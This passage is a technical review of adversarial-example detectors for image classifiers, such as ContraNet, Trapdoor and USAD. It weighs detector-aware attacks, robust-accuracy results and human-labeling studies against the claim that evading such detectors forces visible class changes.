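ContraNet accepts an image when its networks classify the image and its redrawing as a match. To conclude that people would see the predicted class, we must also assume that the detector's output agrees with human judgments of content for every image within the perturbation budget.

In the two-coordinate example, the detector that reads x₁ satisfies this premise, so an attacker can get past it only by making x₁ negative. The detector that reads x₁ + 6x₂ violates the premise and accepts an image whose content hasn't changed.

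Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance agreeing with people on every image would solve the classification task. But ContraNet only has to be right for images within the budget, and it may reject some images that people could label. The proof therefore shows that the premise is demanding, but not that it is false.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a result that allows for rejection. Suppose that a system of classifier and detector accepts a natural image x with the correct label, and accepts no image within a distance ε of x with a wrong one. Then we can build a classifier that labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly, without rejecting any:

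1. Run the system on the perturbed image x̂. If the detector accepts it, return the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because x itself is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so its label must be correct. In the two-coordinate example, the detector that uses x₁ rejects (1, −0.2), but a search within 0.2 of that point finds (1, 0) and returns "positive".

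Tramèr uses this to judge how plausible a detector's results are. If a detector gives a system 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The highest known figure at the time was about 79% without extra training data. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, so a good detector might exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier. Tramèr still considers such a detector surprising, because growing evidence suggests that a lack of data, not computing power, limits robustness, and his construction needs no more data than the detector does.

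The theorem assumes that the original label stays correct for every perturbation within the budget. Addepalli and colleagues consider this true for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If they are right, an attacker at that budget can't turn a clear photograph of a cat into one of a dog, and the dilemma then implies that no attack on a clear photograph can get past ContraNet. This is an inference from the two works, but it makes the premise testable, because a single clear photograph that passes ContraNet with a wrong label would be a counterexample.

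ContraNet missed some attacks at this budget, but Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to label those images, so we can't tell whether any of them is a counterexample.

With a larger budget, an attacker can change the true class, so the dilemma can apply. But the learned comparison is also less reliable on such distorted images, which were absent from its training data, and this is the kind of failure the second route predicts.

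Frosst and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their detector. For images of digits and clothing, L2 distance roughly follows similarity in meaning, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two images with similar content can be far apart in L2 distance. ContraNet's learned comparison addresses this, but the dilemma then depends on how well that comparison was trained.

### What people saw in undetected attacks

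Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, tested the dilemma with people. They say that a defence "deflects" an attack if the attacked image ends up looking like the target class. Their detector also uses a capsule network and accepts an image only if it passes three checks:

- The redrawing under the predicted label is close enough to the image.
- No redrawing under another label is closer.
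- The classifier gives the redrawing the same label as the image.

The detector-aware attack alternates between two steps, an approach taken from *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). One step pushes the image towards the wrong label, and the other makes it more likely to pass the detector.

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,500 images of house numbers. Five people labeled each image. The set contained clean digits, attacks that had fooled the capsule network undetected, and attacks on a conventional network. All attacks had an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

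When attacks were computed on a copy of the capsule network and transferred to the real one, people unanimously chose the target digit for 69.7% of the undetected images. For transferred attacks on the conventional network, the figure was 14.3%. The paper describes the percentage in one place as a share of the images with unanimous labels and in another as a share of all undetected attacks, so the exact rate is uncertain. The difference between the networks is still large and is good evidence that such a detector can force attackers to change images visibly.

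Fewer undetected images looked like the target digit when attacks were computed directly on the capsule network than when they were transferred from another network. An attacker with full knowledge was therefore better at getting past the detector without changing the digit. Selection may explain part of the difference, because images that really look like the target digit are more likely to fool a second network and so tend to be overrepresented among successful transfers.

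For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues show one selected image per class, with a perturbation budget of 25/255. These images have visible features of the target class, but the researchers acknowledge that attacks on this dataset don't reliably produce images that resemble the target class. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for the dilemma with digits than with photographs.

Adversarial training may make the dilemma more effective. Yang and colleagues show an attacked image that looks more like a cat when the classifier ContraNet protects is adversarially trained than when it is an ordinary one. This fits the earlier finding that following the gradients of robust networks tends to change an image visibly.

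In the two-coordinate example, a more robust classifier might use x₁ + 0.5x₂. The shortest perturbation that reaches its decision boundary moves (1, 0) to (0.2, −0.4). Most of that change is in x₁, the content coordinate, whereas the shortest attack on the original classifier changes almost only x₂.

### Images that stay on the manifold

An attacker can evade an off-manifold detector by keeping the image on the manifold, where its distance from natural data is zero. It is then difficult to change the classifier's answer without changing the true class. In the two-coordinate example, this is impossible because on the line x₂ = 0, the classifier's answer changes only when x₁ changes sign, which also changes the true class.

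Other classifiers do make mistakes on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies a task in which each class is a sphere and a point's distance from the centre determines its class. After each gradient step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. This returns the point to its sphere, so it stays on the manifold and keeps its class however far it moves. Stutz and colleagues note that the attack still found misclassified points.

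A detector that only checks whether an image is off the manifold could not flag adversarial images that lie on it, but a detector that checks whether the image matches its label might. Frosst and colleagues point out that their method doesn't assume that adversarial images lie off the manifold. A detector may also be more reliable on the manifold, because it was trained on similar images. This is an inference and isn't guaranteed, since the classifier was also trained on such images and still made mistakes.

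Photographs have no equivalent of rescaling to the original length. Moving along a learned manifold can turn an image of one class into an image of another. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues needed on-manifold changes about six times as large as off-manifold ones to fool a classifier. If the larger change turns the image into a natural example of the predicted class, the classifier is right and both kinds of detector should accept the image.

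Sometimes an image's true class depends on which version people look at. In an image-scaling attack, someone prepares a large picture that shows something different once software shrinks it for the classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ContraNet can't detect this, because the shrunken picture does show the predicted class. They recommend securing the resizing step.

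## What tests of the detectors have found

If ContraNet's dilemma holds, an attacker who knows about the detector can get a wrong label past it only by making the image look like the wrong class. Testing this requires an attack that accounts for the detector and people to label the images that get through. Several research groups have run such attacks, but very few have asked people to label the resulting images.

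### The record of earlier detectors

Besides the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner got past, others have failed against attackers who knew about them. Yang and colleagues compared ContraNet with four other detectors, including MagNet and Feature Squeezing, and acknowledged that later researchers or the original designers had already got past most of those four.

Trapdoor retrains the classifier so that an attacker's search tends to end at planted patterns, which leave a recognisable trace in the network. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 81.1% of PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it. But a benchmark attack that Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021 reduced the robust accuracy of Trapdoor and three other detectors to 0.4% or less at a budget of 8/255.

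Robust accuracy here is the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly or the detector rejects.

### ContraNet against attackers who know about it

Yang and colleagues tested ContraNet on CIFAR-10 against three kinds of detector-aware attack. The attacker knew the classifier, the encoder, the generator and the comparisons.

The benchmark attack did the most damage. The table gives robust accuracy under it, taking the lower figure where the researchers ran two versions.

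| System | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraNet, attack on all its parts | 85.4% | 63.4% | 83.0% |
| ContraNet, attack on the learned comparison only | 79.3% | 38.1% | 77.9% |
| ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Trapdoor | 0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| DLA | 17.0% | 0% | 13.5% |
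| SID | 6.9% | 0% | 1.6% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0% | 38.0% |

ContraNet did far better on the benchmark than the four older detectors, but much worse than it had against attacks not designed to evade it. With perturbations of up to 8/255, 61.9% of the benchmark attacks got through, compared with 9.4% of PGD attacks not designed to evade ContraNet. Rejecting half of all clean images would raise robust accuracy to 77.9%, but few applications could tolerate so many rejections.

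The first two rows show how much the result depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues first attacked every part of ContraNet, which left a robust accuracy of 63.4%. A simpler search against the learned comparison alone lowered it to 38.1%. A better attack may lower it further, so 38.1% is an upper limit on ContraNet's robust accuracy.

Under a detector-aware version of C&W, robust accuracy was between 55.3% and 56.4% in all six variants tested. C&W searches for a small change that succeeds, with no fixed limit on its size, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

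The third attack was PGD, at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. Below 0.1, it worked best when aimed only at the learned comparison. At larger budgets it also had to fool the realism check, and at the largest it had to fool SSIM as well. These results match the earlier tests of each of the three comparisons alone.

Yang and colleagues also found that the gradients of the classifier and of ContraNet were almost perpendicular, so a change that helps fool one does little to fool the other. They suggest that this explains why fooling both is difficult. But two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the finding doesn't show that ContraNet's errors oppose the classifier's. In the earlier example with coordinates, unrelated errors forced the attacker to make a larger change but didn't prevent the attack.

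### Whether the images that got through had changed class

Yang and colleagues report that the images that got past ContraNet tended to be much less adversarial, because they had come to resemble the target class.

They support this by arguing that an image can pass all three comparisons only if it closely resembles its redrawing, which always shows the predicted class. They also follow a few attacked images through ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, and the images look more like the target class as the budget grows.

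They did not ask people to relabel the images or count how many had changed class. The argument depends on the comparisons agreeing with human judgment, which is the premise in dispute. The largest budget in the examples is also 16 times the 8/255 used for the main results, which lets the attacker redraw much of the picture.

The results at small budgets suggest that many attacked images kept their true class. With a budget of 0.01, each pixel changes by less than three of the 255 brightness steps, yet ContraNet accepted a wrong label in 20.7% of the attacks. Some of these may be photographs that the classifier mislabels and ContraNet accepts even without an attack, but by the earlier calculation those make up only about 3.7% of clean images. That leaves about 17% of the photographs for which an almost invisible change caused a wrong label to be accepted.

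Addepalli and colleagues consider the true class unchanged even for perturbations of 8/255, the size at which 61.9% of the attacks succeeded. If they are right, most of the images in those successful attacks still showed the original object, and each that did is a counterexample to the dilemma. Human labels would settle this, but such small changes seem unlikely to have turned so many photographs into something else.

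### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

ContraNet gives much better protection when the classifier is hard to fool. Replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 38.1% to 89.7%. Without ContraNet, the adversarially trained classifier scored 57.1% under AutoAttack. The combination probably works because the attacker has to use more of the allowed perturbation to fool the classifier, which leaves less for fooling the detector.

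Tramèr's theorem gives a way to check whether 89.7% is plausible. The theorem applies to a photograph only if the system accepts the clean version with the correct label and no attack on it succeeds. The paper's figures on clean images imply that the combined system accepts between 77.0% and 85.3% of them with the correct label. If attacks succeed on 10.3% of images, both conditions hold for between 67% and 85%. The result therefore implies that there is a classifier with robust accuracy in that range at 4/255. The range includes 79%, which Tramèr gave as the best known figure, so the claim is believable.

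The test may still overstate the protection, because the attack targeted only the learned comparison. That was ContraNet's weakest part when it guarded an ordinary classifier, but a different part may be weakest when it guards an adversarially trained one. Yang and colleagues leave further study of this combination for later.

The advantage also disappears at large budgets. In the PGD tests with budgets above 0.1, ContraNet tended to do better with the ordinary classifier than with the adversarially trained one. Yang and colleagues consider the attacks on the adversarially trained network less harmful at these budgets, again based on selected images.

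### Attacks that follow a learned manifold

These tests of ContraNet used attacks that change pixels directly, which usually take an image off the manifold. Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, tried to keep the altered images on the manifold. Their system resembles a variational autoencoder but has two encoders, one for natural images and one for altered versions.

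1. The first encoder learns codes for natural images. Training maintains several versions of its weights at once and doesn't force the codes to follow a bell curve, which the researchers believe makes codes less informative.
2. The method treats the manifold as flat around any given code. It takes the codes of a batch of images and uses the Gram-Schmidt procedure, a standard piece of linear algebra, to find a set of perpendicular directions that span them.
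3. The second encoder learns to produce codes that lie a small step from the originals, guided by these directions.
4. A further training step pulls the second encoder's weights towards those of the first, so that the two don't end up describing different manifolds.
5. The decoder turns the altered code into an image. Training rewards images that fool the classifier and stay within a set distance of the original.

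Suppose every code in a batch has the form (a, b, 0). Gram-Schmidt then gives two directions whose third number is 0. Steps along them don't change the third number, so the altered codes stay in the same plane.

The published formula is looser than this because it uses only the signs of the numbers in each direction. If the natural codes lie along the line through (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a step along the line changes the two numbers in the ratio 3 to 4. The signs alone give (1, 1), and an equal step in both numbers leaves the line. The learned step sizes could correct for this, but the method doesn't require them to, so it encourages codes to stay on the manifold without guaranteeing it.

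Dia and colleagues checked the result on the Swiss roll, an artificial dataset of 1,600 points on a rolled-up sheet. In their plots, the altered codes followed the shape of the roll, while the codes of points attacked with PGD did not. They did not report a similar check for images.

They then attacked adversarially trained networks and fooled them on 97.2% of MNIST digits, 87.6% of house numbers and 84.4% of faces. The figure they cite for PGD on MNIST is 88.8%. They also attacked classifiers with certified defences and report a 97.6% success rate against one, at an L-infinity budget of about 1.2, though elsewhere they give the budget for these tests as 0.1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.2 is enough to turn any image into any other, so the result doesn't show a weakness in the certificate.

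These defences were all classifiers built to resist small perturbations, and none could reject an image because its content conflicted with its label. The high success rates therefore don't show whether the images would get past detectors that check semantic consistency, such as ContraNet and Argos.

Ten people also examined 50 images from each dataset. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the altered images made sense, whether they resembled the originals, and whether any visible feature could explain the classifier's mistake. Every answer favoured the attack for digits and faces, as did between 95% and 100% of answers for house numbers.

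The third question is close to a test of whether the class changed, but the participants never named the digit they saw. For ordinary PGD images, participants said in only 42.7% of their answers that nothing visible explained the mistake. These attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, so the result fits the earlier finding that attacks on robust networks tend to change an image visibly.

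### Response profiles under attack

The detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which compares an image with many general descriptions, lost much of its accuracy in detector-aware tests. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

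The table gives results for the PGD, C&W and Flow attacks. Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing its brightness. STL-10 is another set of small colour photographs.

| Dataset and attacker | PGD | C&W | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ignores the detector | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, knows the detector | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| STL-10, ignores the detector | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
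| STL-10, knows the detector | 86.0% | 81.4% | 84.1% |

The average AUC for detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10 is 79.3%, which means that in about one in five pairs of a clean and an attacked image, the detector rated the clean image as more suspicious. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate for these attacks, but it would probably be well below 79%. In a test with PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, an AUC of 98.7% corresponded to a detection rate of 92.9% at 5% false positives.

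In that test, summaries of how strongly an image matched each category caught 74.1% of the attacks alone. Adding the comparison of related descriptions raised this to 84.0%, while adding the check for stability under weak changes raised it to 88.3%.

Four simpler detectors, which judge an image by where its embedding lies relative to those of clean images, did worse. When attackers took each of them into account, their average AUC was between 65.6% and 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 64.8% and 75.2% on STL-10. Response profiles therefore seem to add useful information to an off-manifold check. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how the attacks accounted for the detectors, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. They also report no human labels for the attacked images.

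### Testing images in batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test groups of images instead of single ones. The defender keeps a set of clean images and checks whether a batch of recent queries differs from it. USAD measures two properties of the features that the classifier computes:

- how widely the features are spread across the batch
- how each image's features vary when the detector adds random noise to the image

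USAD combines the differences in both properties into one score. To set the threshold, the defender pools the clean set and the batch, repeatedly splits the images at random into two groups, and calculates the score for each split. The defender flags the batch if its original score is higher than 95% of the scores from the random splits, which keeps the false-alarm rate for clean batches at about 5%.

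Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 4/255. USAD flagged every batch from attacks that weren't designed to evade it, even batches of ten images. The next table shows the share of batches flagged under detector-aware attacks. Each attack targeted the score in its row.

| Score | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
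| Response to noise only | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Both (USAD) | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker could hide the difference in spread more easily than the difference in response to noise, and had the most trouble hiding both at once. Larger batches also helped the detector, because a small difference that is hard to detect in ten images becomes clear in thirty.

These results do not apply to an attacker who needs only one image to succeed. When ten of the 50 images in each batch were attacked, USAD flagged only 35% of the batches, even though the attacks were not designed to evade it. Zhou and colleagues note that as the share of attacked images approaches zero, the chance of an alarm falls towards the false-alarm rate. USAD also doesn't identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial.

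USAD is an off-manifold detector for groups of images. Its designers assume that attacks push images off the manifold and leave them near the classifier's decision boundary. They acknowledge that a harmless change in the kind of images people send could also trigger the detector. USAD never compares an image's content with its label, so its results aren't direct evidence about ContraNet's dilemma.

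### A case from robotics

In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) make a claim about robots that is similar to ContraNet's dilemma. Some robot controllers use a world model, a network that predicts the next few moments as a series of latent codes. The paper studies attacks that slightly alter the robot's camera image to corrupt this prediction.

The detector uses the part of the world model that removes noise during generation. Roughly speaking, this part should make small corrections to a natural-looking future and larger ones to a corrupted future, so the detector uses the size of these corrections to estimate distance from the learned manifold.

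In the detector-aware test, the attacker balanced corrupting the future against keeping the detector's score low. Corruption is one minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean futures, so 0 means the attack didn't change the direction of the latent code.

| Weight given to evading the detector | Corruption | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.156 | 31% |
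| 8 | 0.064 | 6% |

The table supports a trade-off between evasion and corruption, but not Chen and colleagues' stronger conclusion that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the corruption. At a weight of 2, the detector usually scored the attacked futures as more natural than the clean ones, yet 56% of the original corruption remained. For comparison, random noise with a budget of 0.2 caused a corruption of 0.013.

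The test also used a very small sample of four simulated tasks. The AUC values match 14/16, 5/16 and 1/16, which is consistent with comparing four clean futures with four attacked ones.

Corruption is measured as a latent distance, so it doesn't show whether the meaning of the predicted future changed. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the robot's task from the predicted future. Even when the attacker ignored the detector, the corruption made this classifier choose the wrong task in only 12% of cases. No one has tested whether the corruption that remains when the attacker evades the detector would mislead a robot.

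*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that network traffic generated with a diffusion model lowered the AUC of a manifold-based detector by up to 26.7 percentage points more than ordinary attacks did. This is weak evidence about images, because traffic records have no visible content for people to label.

### The tests compared

The table brings together the studies that bear most directly on the argument, including the earlier test by Qin and colleagues with house numbers.

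| Study | On or off the manifold | Kind of detector | Detector-aware attack | Class checked by people | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Not measured | Image-label | Yes | Yes | In transferred attacks, people unanimously saw the target digit in 69.7% of undetected images |
| Yang and colleagues | Not measured | Image-label | Yes | No | Robust accuracy of 38.1% at 8/255, or 89.7% with an adversarially trained classifier |
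| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Not measured | Off-manifold and stability | Yes | No | Average AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Assumed to be off | Off-manifold, for batches | Yes | No | Flagged 81.8% of batches of ten images |
| Chen and colleagues | Judged by the detector's own score | Off-manifold, for predicted futures | Yes | No | AUC of 31% with 56% of the corruption left |
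| Dia and colleagues | Meant to stay on; checked only on artificial data | None | No | Partly, with yes-or-no questions | Fooled adversarially trained networks on 84.4% to 97.2% of images |

No study appears to report results for every column. Qin and colleagues came closest. They tested a semantic-consistency detector against a detector-aware attack and used labels from people, but they did not measure how far the undetected images lay from the manifold.
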